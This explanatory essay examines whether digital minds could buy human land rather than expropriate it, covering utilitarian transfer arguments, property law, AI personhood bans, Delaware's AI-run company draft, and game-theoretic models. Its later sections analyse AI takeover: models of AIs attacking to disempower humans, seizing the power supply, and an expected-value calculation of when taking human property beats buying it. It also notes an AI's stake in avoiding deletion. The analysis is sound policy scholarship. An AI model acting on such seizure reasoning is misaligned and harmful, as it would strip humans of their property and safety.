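# Purchase of human property by digital minds as an alternative to expropriation

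## What would it mean for digital minds to buy instead of take?

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. If some digital minds had interests that matter morally, and could get far more well-being out of land, energy or computing hardware than humans do, there would seem to be a moral case for moving these holdings from humans to digital minds. Doing so without consent is expropriation, even if the owners are compensated. One possible alternative is for digital minds to offer to buy the property with their own money, which leaves each owner free to accept or refuse.

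The problem comes from recent philosophical writing on digital minds, but the main tools for examining the answer are decades older. Economists and lawyers developed them while thinking about straying cattle, noisy neighbours and the repeal of tariffs, so applying their results to digital minds takes some care.

### The argument for transferring everything

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) uses the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets well-being from resources with superhuman efficiency. It lists nine ways digital minds might become super-beneficiaries. One is by needing fewer resources to live. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. Hardware might also run a humanlike mind thousands of times faster than a brain, so that the mind would experience thousands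 of years in one calendar year. Digital minds might also feel more pleasure, because a designer could leave out the boredom and satiety that limit it in humans.

The idea comes from the "utility monster" that the philosopher Robert Nozick described in 1974, a creature that always gains more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Nozick meant it as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most total well-being. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers may one day be able to build something like it.

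If only total well-being counts, each unit of resources should go wherever it produces the most, and a super-beneficiary gets more out of it than a human would. This holds even though a being that already has a lot usually gains less from having more, because software can be copied as fast as the supply of hardware allows, so there can always be new digital minds that have nothing yet. Shulman and Bostrom describe the claims of such a population as effectively insatiable. They conclude that on a simple utilitarian view, with everyone complying, humans ought to transfer all resources to super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish, unless humans are still useful for something. They do not recommend this, and favour a compromise in which humans keep a very small share of a much richer world.

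*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a commentary from Arb Research, argues that Shulman and Bostrom conflate numbers with efficiency. A huge population of digital minds might have most of the world's well-being without being any better than humans at turning resources into it. That seems right, although numbers still matter to the argument because they keep the demand for resources from running out. The commentary also objects that there is no agreed way to show that one mind's pleasure is more intense than another's. This is less of a problem for the point about living costs. If a digital mind could live a life much like a human's for a hundredth of the energy, the two would be fairly easy to compare. But the commentary notes that Shulman and Bostrom give little evidence that living costs would be so low.

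Many moral theories block the conclusion even if the premises about efficiency hold. Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even when they would bring about the best results. Shulman and Bostrom remark that such theories often treat giving one's own possessions to whoever would gain most as admirable but not required, and redistributing other people's possessions as impermissible. In its commentary, Arb Research suggests they may be overconfident that such giving is not required, because at least one philosopher has argued that contractualism, usually classed as deontological, demands as much giving as utilitarianism does. Even if that argument succeeds, it concerns what owners ought to give and does not permit anyone else to take their property.

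Someone who accepts both the efficiency claim and the ban on taking believes that the resources would do more good elsewhere but that nobody may move them there without the owners' agreement. The natural next question is what it would cost to get that agreement.

### Gift, sale and two kinds of taking

The transfer argument leaves open how resources should move from humans to digital minds. Much of the moral difference between kinds of transfer depends on whether the owner agrees and whether the owner is paid. If the owner agrees, the transfer is a gift when the owner asks for nothing and a sale when they agree to a price. A transfer without the owner's agreement is a taking, either with compensation, as when a government pays for land it seizes for a road, or without it, as in theft and confiscation.

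In the utilitarian scenario with perfect compliance, human owners would recognise their duty and give away everything they own. Few real owners would do this, and without their cooperation the transfer becomes a taking. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) treats expropriation as a practical danger as well as a moral one. If wars, revolutions and expropriations happened as often as they have historically, but on the faster timescale of a digital society, a human with a normal lifespan would have to survive an implausible number of them.

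Lawyers distinguish between a sale and a taking with compensation. In *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, Calabresi and Melamed (1972) start from the observation that a legal system has to decide both who owns what and how to protect the owner. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the thing must buy it in a voluntary transaction at a value the seller agrees to, and the seller has "a veto if the buyer does not offer enough". Under a liability rule, someone else may take or destroy the thing by paying a value that an organ of the state determines, even if the owner objects that it was worth more. Calabresi and Melamed add a third category, inalienability, for cases in which the law forbids a sale even between a willing buyer and seller.

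One house can fall under all of these rules. In their example, a property rule protects Taney's house when his neighbour Marshall wants to buy it. Only a liability rule protects it when the government takes it by eminent domain, the power to acquire private property for public use in exchange for compensation. If Taney is drunk, the law does not let him sell the house at all.

"Respecting human property" could therefore describe two different arrangements with digital minds. Human owners might be able to veto a sale to any digital mind acting as a private buyer, but have only a right to compensation if a state in which digital minds held most of the votes took their property. Shulman and Bostrom point out that ordinary democratic principles would give a large digital majority control over the system of property rights. The purchase proposal therefore has to guarantee that owners can refuse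 a sale and have that refusal upheld, as well as that they are paid if they sell.

The veto matters because outsiders are bad at guessing what things are worth to their owners. Calabresi and Melamed imagine that Taney says his land is worth $12,000 to him after several neighbours have sold identical tracts for $10,000. He may be lying to get a better price, or he may be attached to the place. An assessor has no good way to find out, so eminent domain pays the land's "objective" value, even though this is known to be too little in some cases. Calabresi and Melamed do not treat this as a decisive objection to liability rules, because negotiation can cost so much that a transfer that would benefit everyone never happens unless an outsider sets the price.

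A property rule also protects owners only as far as it is enforced. If Taney owns a cabbage patch and Marshall is bigger, Marshall gets the cabbage unless the state stops him. In a world with digital minds, humans may well be in Taney's position, owning property that a stronger party could take.

### One plot of land, two starting points

Suppose a human owns a plot of land with a good power connection, and a digital mind wants to put servers on it. The owner's minimum price, which economists call willingness to accept, is 100 in some currency. The digital mind's maximum bid, or willingness to pay, is 400. The difference of 300 is the surplus, the total the two can gain from a sale. At a price of 250, each gains 150, because the human gets 150 more than the minimum and the digital mind pays 150 less than its maximum. Any price from 100 to 400 would leave both at least as well off as before.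 At 110, the human would gain only 10, while the digital mind would gain 290.

If the digital mind owned the plot to begin with, it would sell for no less than 400. The human would bid at most 80, less than the earlier 100 because the human would start out poorer without the plot, so no sale would take place.

| | Human owns the plot at first | Digital mind owns the plot at first |
|---|---|---|
| Sale | Yes, at 250 | No, since 80 is less than 400 |
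| Who has the plot afterwards | Digital mind | Digital mind |
| What the human has from the plot | 250 in money | Nothing |

The servers go up either way. What the first owner's identity decides is whether the human ends up with 250 or with nothing.

The economist Ronald Coase made this pattern famous in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) with the example of a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a farmer's land. Two steers destroy 3 tons of crop a year, three destroy 6, and each ton is worth $1. If the cattle-raiser is liable for the damage, adding the third steer costs an extra $3 in compensation. If the cattle-raiser is not liable, the farmer would pay up to $3 to have the herd cut from three to two, so keeping the third steer means giving up $3. The cattle-raiser faces the same cost and keeps the same number of cattle in both cases, and the law determines only who pays whom.

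The economist George Stigler named this the Coase theorem, though Coase never set out to prove one. There are now dozens of versions, and they do not all agree. *The Coase Theorem at Sixty* (Medema 2020) gives a careful statement in two parts. If people are rational and transactions cost nothing, resources will end up allocated efficiently however the law first distributes the rights to them. The allocation will also be the same under any initial distribution of rights if some further conditions hold, chiefly that people's wealth does not limit the values they can express.

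The second part can fail. If the digital mind valued the land at only 90, as buyer or as seller, a human who owned the plot would refuse 90, and a human who did not own it would offer no more than 80, so the plot would stay with whoever had it first. Both outcomes are efficient in the economist's sense, because neither leaves a further trade that both parties would accept. At 400, the digital mind's valuation is so far above both human figures that it ends up with the plot whoever owns it first. The more extreme the super-beneficiary's bid, the less initial ownership matters for the use of the land, though it still matters just as much for the human's finances.

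In the same article, Coase called the assumption that bargaining is free "very unrealistic" and listed the costs: finding the other party, telling them what is on offer, negotiating, drawing up a contract, and checking that everyone keeps to it. Economists call these transaction costs. If they came to 310 for the plot, they would exceed the surplus of 300, and the human would keep the land. Had the digital mind owned it from the start, the land would already be in the use that produces more value. So when bargaining is costly, the first assignment of rights affects how well resources get used, which gives people who care about efficiency a reason to argue over it. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, Coase (1991) described the theorem as a "stepping stone" towards the study of economies in which transactions are costly. A defender of purchase who cites the theorem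 as proof that ownership does not matter is ignoring those costs.

### Efficiency and consent

Economists judge changes like these by two standards. A Pareto improvement leaves someone better off and nobody worse off. The sale at 250 is a Pareto improvement as long as it harms no third party. (Some sales do. In Calabresi and Melamed's example, Taney sells his land to a polluter, which lowers the value of Marshall's land next door.) A Kaldor–Hicks improvement is a change whose winners gain enough that they could compensate the losers and still come out ahead. If the digital mind just took the plot, it would gain 400 and the human would lose 100, which is a Kaldor–Hicks improvement but not a Pareto improvement.

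*Kaldor-Hicks compensation* (Feldman) explains that the compensation in this second standard is hypothetical. The economist Nicholas Kaldor had in mind the repeal of the English Corn Laws in 1846, which helped people who bought bread and hurt landowners. He thought it was enough that the gainers could have fully compensated the landowners, and he considered whether to actually pay them a political question. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, adopted the same test with more unease. He did not think that losers always deserve compensation, but observed that reforms had usually gone through without it, so that economic progress had "accumulated a roll of victims". Humans who lost their holdings to super-beneficiaries without payment would add many more victims, but the Kaldor–Hicks standard would provide no grounds for objecting.

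Taking property with compensation may or may not be a Pareto improvement. Suppose the human values the plot at 100. If the digital mind seizes it and pays 60, the human is 40 worse off. If it pays 120, the human is 20 better off, and the change is a Pareto improvement even though the owner did not consent. In principle, a well-informed authority could therefore make everyone better off without anyone's consent.

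The authority would need to know that the owner's minimum is 100, but only the owner knows that, and the owner has reason to exaggerate. In a sale, nobody has to work out the exact figure, because an owner who accepts 250 has shown that the plot was worth no more than that to them. Refusals are informative too. Suppose the plot was the family home and the owner's true minimum was 500. A digital mind that valued it at only 400 would fail to buy it, as it should, since the transfer would destroy 100 of value. A forced transfer at an assessed 200 would have gone through. In the first example, a forced transfer at exactly 100 would leave the owner no better or worse off, and the digital mind would get the entire surplus.

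This is why a sale seems to offer both efficiency and consent. The plot goes to the party that will pay more for it, and the sale respects the deontologist's ban on redistributing other people's possessions, provided that the owner's agreement was informed and free enough to count. A sale also avoids the problem of comparing pleasures across different kinds of minds, because each party only has to compare the plot with a sum of money. But the digital mind's bid of 400 depends on how much money it has as well as how much it would gain, so the sale alone does not show that the plot has gone where it will produce the most well-being.

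A sale also wouldn't satisfy the strict utilitarian with whom the argument began. Pareto improvements start from whatever distribution of property exists, and Hicks noted that there are indefinitely many efficient arrangements, which differ in who is rich. In the example, owning the plot at the outset is worth 250 to the human. That money is a claim on energy, hardware and land, and on the simple utilitarian view it should have gone to run more digital minds. The transfer argument therefore also applies to the 250 that the human holds after selling the plot at a fair price.

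## Could a digital mind own property and earn the money to buy it?

To buy the plot for 250, the digital mind would need the legal right to own land and 250 to spend. In the United States in late 2026, no AI system can own anything in its own right.

To buy property, a digital mind would need the legal capacity to own it and to make contracts, so that its promise to pay and the seller's promise to hand over the property are binding. It would also need to be able to sue, in case the seller takes the money and refuses to leave, and to be sued, in case it stops paying. Human sellers have the most reason to care that the buyer can be sued, because its promises are worth very little if no court can enforce them.

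Lawyers call anything that can own property and be sued a legal person. The label doesn't imply consciousness. A corporation, for example, is a legal person that can own a factory and be sued over it, but people don't think it has feelings.

### The personhood bans

AI systems are by default the property of the companies that create them, as Salib and Goldstein point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). Today, a contract between a human and a very capable AI would be "unenforceable at best".

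The US state of Idaho passed a law against legal personhood for AI in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but that alone does not make it law. Tony Rost, who runs the organisation The Harder Problem, gives this tally in The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* and lists further bills pending in Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri.

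The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood for artificial intelligence, plants, weather, bodies of water or astronomical objects. The grouping of AI with natural objects has a political explanation. Washington's bill copies the list, and its sponsor introduced it three months after voters in Everett gave legal rights to a river. The Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged Utah's law on separation-of-powers grounds, and Rost describes the case as pending.

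Ohio's House Bill 469 would bar AI systems from owning, controlling or holding title to any form of property, according to Strohacker's (2025) *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* for the state's Legislative Service Commission. Any assets associated with an AI would be attributed to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. Money left to an AI in a will, for example, would presumably go to its developer or operator. The bill's definition of AI includes artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, so being more advanced than today's systems would hardly exempt a digital mind. In April 2026 the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page still showed the bill in committee.

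Rost objects that such laws close the question permanently, with no expiry date and no mechanism for scientific review. That overstates the problem, since a legislature can repeal its own statutes, though someone would have to persuade a majority to do so. Rost accepts that no current AI is a strong candidate for consciousness, but cites a survey in which 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30 percent that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within a decade. If they are right, the bans may harm no digital mind today but could already be in force when the first ones arrive.

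### An AI in charge of a company

Delaware, the legal home of more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, is considering a law that would create an Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. An AI agent would manage the company's daily affairs, and the company could hold and dispose of property at the agent's direction. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, and John Nay, who heads the firm Norm Ai, set out the plan in Fortune (2026). Both have a stake in it, since Patibanda-Sanchez would run the scheme and Nay founded the firm building it (Stan 2026, *Delaware AIC*). On 19 November, Quinn (2026) reported in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that the bill was still a draft and had not reached the state's General Assembly.

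The draft is the Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026). To see how it would work, suppose a Delaware firm called Harbor LLC wants an AI to buy and manage server sites.

Harbor first applies to a state committee, describing the business and its risks, proving that it has enough money, and swearing that it can terminate the AI agent. If the committee approves, Harbor files a certificate to form a new company, Harbor AIC, and states what the company is for. Harbor becomes its sole "member", the draft's word for the owner. A member has to be a living human being or an ordinary Delaware business, so neither an AI agent nor another AIC can be one. Harbor must put in enough cash to meet a minimum that the Secretary of State sets, and add more whenever the AIC falls short.

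Harbor then names an AI agent as the manager. The agent runs the company's business without routine human supervision and documents each action. The AIC can sue, be sued, and do whatever is "necessary or convenient" for its stated purpose. The draft has no separate clause on owning property, but the power to own it seems to follow from this general power, and the rules for closing an AIC provide for transferring its assets. So the AI could choose the plot, negotiate with the owner and agree on a price of 250, and Harbor AIC would hold the title.

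However, an AIC may test its business only with a "counterparty", which the draft defines as an entity, and an entity is never an individual under the draft. Read literally, this would stop Harbor AIC from buying land that a human owned personally, although it could buy from that human's company or trust. This may be a drafting slip, because the draft also includes instructions for counterparties on where to complain about consumer protection.

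The arrangement is also temporary. Each test has to finish within 24 months, and the whole programme would last 30 months. Before dealing with anyone, the AIC must disclose the expected end date and the limits on its owner's liability. A seller who had agreed to ten years of instalments would want to know who would pay them after the test ended.

The objections from Congress have so far come mainly from one committee chairman. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October requesting documents on safety assessments and industry involvement. Comer is concerned that an AI manager could shield owners and investors from liability for harm, and he warned that the investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state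 AI initiatives. In the headline of his press release, carried by Targeted News Service, he also complains of a lack of transparency. Quinn points out that the draft would exempt many of the records companies submit to regulators from Delaware's freedom of information law.

The worry about liability has some basis in the text. If Harbor AIC is adequately capitalised, Harbor does not have to pay for harm the AIC causes, unless Harbor used the AIC for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or let it do business that Harbor knew or should have known was outside the AIC's purpose. Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, told the *Financial Times* that the shield seemed too generous. Supporters reply that a legal identity makes autonomous systems' actions traceable and gives victims something to sue.

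### Managing property and owning it

Even if Delaware passed the draft unchanged, the AI would own nothing. Harbor AIC would own the plot, Harbor LLC would own Harbor AIC, and Harbor's shareholders would own Harbor LLC. The AI would decide how to use the land, but the profits would belong to Harbor, which could withdraw them as long as enough capital remained. Harbor could also change the AI's "structure, abilities, and training", or dissolve Harbor AIC and collect whatever was left after paying its debts. Only Harbor could sue in Harbor AIC's name to enforce its rights.

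An AI agent called Luna already manages Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, where it hires staff and decides on stock and prices, as Quinn describes. A human manager could do all of that without owning any of the stock. A closer parallel is the slave in Roman law, who could run a business with a fund called a *peculium*. Some slaves saved enough to buy their freedom, but the fund legally belonged to the master.

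The difference is crucial to the purchase proposal, which would move land to digital minds because they would get more well-being from it. If the AI buys the plot for Harbor, the land will be used to benefit Harbor's shareholders, and the AI's own well-being counts only if they choose to care about it. Ohio's bill would rule out even this arrangement, at least for Ohio companies, because it bars AI systems from serving as officers, directors or managers.

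A legislature could give digital minds something short of ownership by allowing trusts for their care, like those American states allow for pets. In a pet trust, a human trustee spends the money, and another human can go to court if the trustee misuses it. Similar trusts for digital minds would fit what *AI welfare vs. AI rights*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, describes as the welfare approach, which treats AIs as passive recipients of care. The essay contrasts this with a rights approach that could give them legal autonomy.

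A trustee could buy the plot on a digital mind's behalf, at a price the owner accepted, without anyone recognising the mind as a person. But the trustee would have to judge how much the plot was worth to the digital mind. The assessor who had to work out what Taney's land was worth to Taney faced the same difficulty, and the trustee would be guessing about a very unfamiliar kind of mind. The digital mind could tell the trustee what it wanted, but if the trustee always did as it asked, the mind would have most of what ownership gives, apart from the power to enforce it.

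### The dispute over letting AIs own things

Salib and Goldstein want AIs that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work to have the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue in tort for harm. Their main reason is human safety. They use a game-theoretic model to argue that AIs able to trade with humans would gain more from peace than from conflict. This argument would apply even to AIs without consciousness or well-being. They point out that the law already gives these rights to corporations, which are also intelligent, goal-seeking and imperfectly aligned with what humans want.

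Salib and Goldstein are less hopeful about rights that protect an AI's well-being directly, such as a right against arbitrary shutdown, than about property and contract rights. They describe well-being rights as roughly zero-sum, since whatever the AI gains the humans lose, while a contract leaves both sides better off. They also doubt that humans could credibly promise to keep honouring well-being rights as AIs became more capable. But a buyer would probably need both kinds of right. A digital mind that saves for twenty years to buy a plot of land gets little from the purchase if its developer can delete the mind the following year. Salib and Goldstein claim only that protection from shutdown would not be enough by itself to prevent conflict.

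Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, argue that a machine is the wrong sort of thing to have rights, so it makes no sense to talk of granting or denying it any. If this is a claim about what the law can do, corporations look like a counterexample, because legislatures have given them property rights even though they exist mostly on paper. A defender can reply that a corporation's rights ultimately serve the humans behind it, while a machine that owned land for itself would have no humans behind it.

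That reply is reasonable, but the dispute then becomes whether the machine has interests of its own. The purchase proposal assumes for the sake of argument that some digital minds do. Anyone who denies this doesn't face the problem that purchase is meant to solve, because there is no reason to transfer human land to a machine with no moral claims.

A more practical objection seems to motivate legislators. According to The Regulatory Review, the sponsor of Oklahoma's bill presented it as a way to stop companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI". If a self-driving lorry owned itself and injured a pedestrian, its manufacturer could argue that the lorry was liable.

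Salib and Goldstein can answer that an AI with property has something to lose. A court can order it to pay damages, whereas an AI that owns nothing and already expects humans to switch it off has little reason to fear further punishment. They therefore think AIs must have private-law rights before the law can impose duties on them. Their answer works only if the AI that causes the harm has enough money to pay for it. Rost answers the legislators that they could keep companies liable and still make the bans expire after ten years, so that a later legislature would have to reconsider the question.

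### Selling to a buyer with almost no assets

New AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split one business among many of them, each with very little capital. Someone harmed by one entity can then claim only what that entity has. Many of the entities may also run on the same underlying model, so a single defect can make them all cause harm at once. Claudio Zucca, of the European Investment Bank, studies the problem in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026).

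Zucca writes about the cost of accidents. A seller who accepts payment over time runs a similar risk, but can refuse the deal. Suppose the owner of the plot agrees to take 50 now and 200 over the next ten years from an entity with 5 in the bank. If the entity fails after the first payment, the seller has given up land worth at least 100 to them and received 50. An ordinary mortgage would help, because the seller could take the plot back.

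Mortgages help much less when many buyers share a defect. Suppose a bank finances a thousand of these sales, each to a different AI buyer with a 2 percent chance of failing in any given year. If the failures are independent, the bank can expect about 20 a year and will very rarely have more than 40, so it can keep enough in reserve to cover 40. If all the buyers run on one model and fail only when it does, the bank will have no failures in most years and a thousand about once every 50 years. The average is still 20 a year, but a reserve for 40 failures is nearly useless against a thousand. The bank would also have to sell a thousand repossessed plots at the same time, probably at very low prices.

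Capital rules may not fix this. Zucca mentions insurance regulation's 99.5 percent standard, which roughly means holding enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. A shared failure that happens once in 300 years falls outside that standard, so the standard gives little reason to prevent one. Zucca would rather add up liability across all entities under common control, make developers liable for harm from defects in their models, and require them to hold capital to pay for it.

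Under the Delaware draft, each AIC is solely liable for its own debts, and the capital minimum applies to each AIC separately. The draft's main obstacles to splitting a business among several AICs are the separate application required for every innovation and the $1,000 annual tax on each AIC. Zucca's first remedy would also be hard to apply to digital minds that owned themselves. If a mind copied itself and the copy signed the contract, a court would have to decide whether the original was responsible for the debt.

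A human seller's simplest protection is to insist on the full price before handing over the land, so the digital mind needs the money up front.

### Wages, investments, gifts and endowments

Suppose a digital mind owns itself, earns 100 a year and spends 95 on the electricity and hardware it needs to keep running. It can save 5 a year, so it would need 20 years to buy a plot priced at 100. If it ran a thousand times faster than a human brain, this would feel like 20,000 years. That price is also the least the seller would accept. If the plot were priced at 250, as in the earlier example, the mind would have to save for 50 years.

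These figures are very sensitive to the gap between the wage and the running costs:

| Wage | Running costs | Saved each year | Years to save 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 95 | 5 | 20 |
| 96 | 95 | 1 | 100 |
| 95 | 95 | 0 | Never |

Standard economics suggests that the bottom row is a real danger. If anyone can run another copy of the mind for 95 and hire it out for 100, they make a profit of 5. People will keep making copies until the wage falls to 95, and at that point none of the copies can save. The extra copies also need electricity and land for their servers, so they are likely to push up both running costs and the price of the plot. A limit on copying would slow this, and so would a skill that other minds could not reproduce.

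Digital minds might not get all of their wages either. A developer who paid for the training will want that money back, and each mind could repay its share out of its earnings. Because one training run can produce many copies, the share might be modest. If it were 50, with no interest, our mind would need 10 years to repay it before starting the 20 years of saving. With interest at 5 percent, repayment would take about 14 years. A debt of 100 at that rate would cost 5 a year in interest alone, so the mind would pay forever without reducing it.

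A digital mind could barter instead of paying money. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, humans provide computing power and the AI provides a cure for a deadly cancer. A mind that could get computing power this way might not need to buy the land under the servers.

If the mind invested its 5 a year at a 5 percent return, it would have 100 after about 14 years instead of 20. If the plot's price also rose by 3 percent a year, the mind would need about 22 years, and if its savings earned nothing it would never catch up. It could instead borrow 100 and buy the plot immediately. At 5 percent, the interest would take its entire surplus, so the loan would only make sense if the plot raised its income or lowered its running costs. A mind whose wage only covered its running costs would have nothing to invest.

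Gifts are an easier source of money than work because they don't depend on a digital mind's wage. Humans could leave money to digital minds they had worked with or become fond of, as some already do for their pets. Rich digital minds could also support poorer ones. The recipient would still need the legal capacity to own the gift, or a trustee to hold it. The size of such gifts is hard to predict, and a mind that nobody had met would be unlikely to get one.

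A starting endowment would solve poverty directly. A digital mind that started with 100 could buy the plot on its first day, or invest the money at 5 percent and earn 5 a year, doubling what it saves from its wage. But endowing every new mind would require some control over copying. If a mind could make a million copies of itself, and each copy had a right to 100, somebody would owe them 100 million.

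It also matters who provides the endowment. If the law made developers pay, they would create a mind only when they expected to recover the endowment and their other costs, so there would probably be fewer digital minds. If the state paid by taxing humans, the purchase would start to look like expropriation. Suppose the state collects 250 from human taxpayers and gives it to a digital mind to buy the plot. The seller has agreed to the price and is better off, unless the tax fell mostly on them. But humans as a group have paid 250 in tax and received 250 for the plot, so they have given it up for no net payment.

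## Why would digital minds pay for what they might be able to take?

A digital mind that can afford the plot still needs a reason to pay for it. If it could take the plot and get away with it, it would have the land and keep its 250. While humans control the police and the courts, fear of punishment may be reason enough to pay. But the purchase proposal also has to work later, when digital minds might be strong enough to win a fight over property.

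Writing on AI safety includes two arguments that paying would often be in digital minds' interest, even if they cared nothing about humans. One depends on what AIs need from each other, and the other on what they need from humans.

### The fear of being next

Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, asks why the rest of the United States doesn't take Alaska's property, which is worth roughly $1 trillion even without federal holdings. The other 49 states have enough votes to amend the constitution and would easily win a war. Assadi thinks they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mostly because every other owner would realise their property might be taken next. People would then work and invest less, so even owners who lost nothing would find less to buy.

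Suppose that AIs can earn wages and own land, shares and bonds. They would come to rely on the contracts and markets that make those things valuable. If a coalition of AIs then took everything humans own, every AI would learn that a strong coalition can take a weaker group's property, and would have to wonder whether its own could be taken next. An AI that foresees this has a reason to keep paying for what it wants, and to want other AIs to do the same.

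Assadi's main historical evidence is War Communism, under which the Bolsheviks nationalised Russian industry without compensation and requisitioned the peasants' crops from 1918 to 1921. In the AXRP podcast episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he says that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. Russia was also coming out of the First World War and fighting a civil war, so confiscation can't explain the whole collapse. And because the Bolsheviks were taking from the people who grew the grain, taking from humans who no longer produced anything would not reduce output in the same way.

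The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, similarly objects that AIs could take from those who do no useful work and leave everyone else alone. Assadi replies that an AI that is useful today will become obsolete when better models replace it, and will then be living on its savings, just like the humans. If AIs have by then established that those who do no useful work lose their property, it will lose its savings too.

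Filan then imagines top AIs that will never become obsolete and do 60 percent of all work, while weaker AIs do the rest. Assadi thinks the weaker AIs might strike or demand higher wages if they saw humans lose everything. But the top AIs could destroy them and run more copies of themselves on the captured hardware, a temptation that human conquerors have never had. Assadi answers that the weaker AIs could wreck their own data centre first, and that simple, repetitive jobs may always suit small, cheap models, which the winners would have to rebuild. They agree that it is an open question how easily a threatened AI could destroy its own hardware.

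### What peaceful trade is worth

Salib and Goldstein treat humans and AIs as two players in a game. Each can leave the other alone or attack it, which means trying to disempower it permanently. The payoffs are in arbitrary units.

| | Without AI rights | With enforceable contracts and repeated trade |
|---|---|---|
| Both attack | 1,000 each | 1,000 each |
| Only one attacks | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other | 5,000 for the attacker, 0 for the other |
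| Neither attacks | 3,000 each | More than 5,000 each |

When an AI has no rights and humans leave it alone, it gets 3,000 by staying peaceful and 5,000 by attacking. If humans attack, it gets 0 by staying peaceful and 1,000 by attacking. Attacking is better for the AI whatever it expects humans to do, and humans face the same figures. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have got 3,000 by staying peaceful.

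A peace treaty would not help, because if one side broke it by destroying the other, no court would be left to hear the case. But courts can enforce small contracts. In the model, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, and the two sides can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained from a successful attack.

An AI now does best by trading if it expects humans to keep trading. If it expects them to attack, it still does best by attacking, since a payoff of 1,000 is better than 0. Peace and war are both stable, and which one happens depends on what each side expects from the other. Salib and Goldstein therefore want humans to grant rights early, while AIs are still weak. Humans would be giving up some of what they could extract from those AIs, which would show that they were sincere about granting them rights.

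The figure of 1,667 assumes that a trade in the distant future counts as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally only increase the number of rounds needed. That is true only if the discount is very small. If every trade has a 0.1 percent chance of being the last, each side can expect 1,000 trades worth 3,000, so the expected gains never reach 5,000. If the chance is 0.05 percent, the expected total is 6,000 and peace is the better choice. The result therefore depends heavily on how often the two sides trade. At one trade an hour, they would complete 1,667 in about ten weeks, and a small yearly risk of a breakdown would hardly matter.

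### Whether humans still have something to sell

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that trade in resources alone protects humans only until humans have traded those resources away. This is a problem for the purchase proposal, because every purchase leaves humans with less that digital minds want to buy. Their argument holds in the long run only if AIs want human labour.

Salib and Goldstein think AIs might want to trade with humans even if AIs were better at every task. Their example is Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still pays Betty $300 to do it, because doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. An AI that was short of chips might likewise hire humans to maintain its servers, because humans don't need chips to live. But humans do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein concede that an AI short of energy would have a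 strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans "starve in the dark". The digital mind in our example wants the plot for its power connection, so it might be short of energy and have that incentive.

Assadi's argument doesn't depend on human labour. Humans could live entirely off their investments, because each AI's concern for its own property would protect them. If he is right, the owner who sold the plot for 250 can stay safe after selling, provided the money is held in the same banks and markets that the AIs rely on. The purchase proposal leaves humans with money instead of land, so it works only if something like Assadi's argument is true.

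### Buying and taking compared

As before, the plot is worth 400 to the digital mind and costs 250, so buying it yields 150. Suppose that trying to take it costs 30 in planning and force, whether or not the attempt works. With probability q the attempt succeeds and the mind keeps the plot. Otherwise it loses 300 of its own holdings to fines, confiscation or damage. The expected gain from taking is

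400q − 300(1 − q) − 30.

At q = 0.6, taking the property yields 240 − 120 − 30 = 90, so buying is better. At q = 0.9, taking it yields 360 − 30 − 30 = 300, twice the gain from buying. The two options are equal when q is about 0.69.

| Chance that taking succeeds | Expected gain from taking | Highest price at which buying is as good |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 90 | 310 |
| 0.8 | 230 | 170 |
| 0.9 | 300 | 100 |

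The last column shows that the mind's strength affects the price even if nobody takes anything. At q = 0.9 the mind would pay no more than 100, which is the least the owner would accept, so the owner would gain nothing from the sale. Whether a sale made under such a threat is valid is a separate question. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that would destroy 20 percent of all resources, with each side equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40 percent from fighting, so they can bargain over the 20 percent that peace would save. If the AIs had a 95 percent chance of winning, they could expect 76 percent from war and humans 4 percent. Both sides would still have a reason to avoid the war, but humans might get only slightly more than 4 percent from a bargain.

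At q = 0.6, a mind with no holdings would risk only the 30 and could expect 210 from taking. A mind with 300 at stake could expect only 90. Owning property deters taking less as success becomes more likely. At q = 0.9, the mind would need to have 1,800 at stake for buying to be as good as taking.

The calculation leaves out any damage the attempt does to the plot and to future trade with humans, as well as the loss of confidence that worries Assadi. Suppose the mind has another 10,000 invested, and any attempt to take human land makes those investments fall by 2 percent. That costs it 200, so at q = 0.9 taking the plot yields only 100 and the mind should buy.

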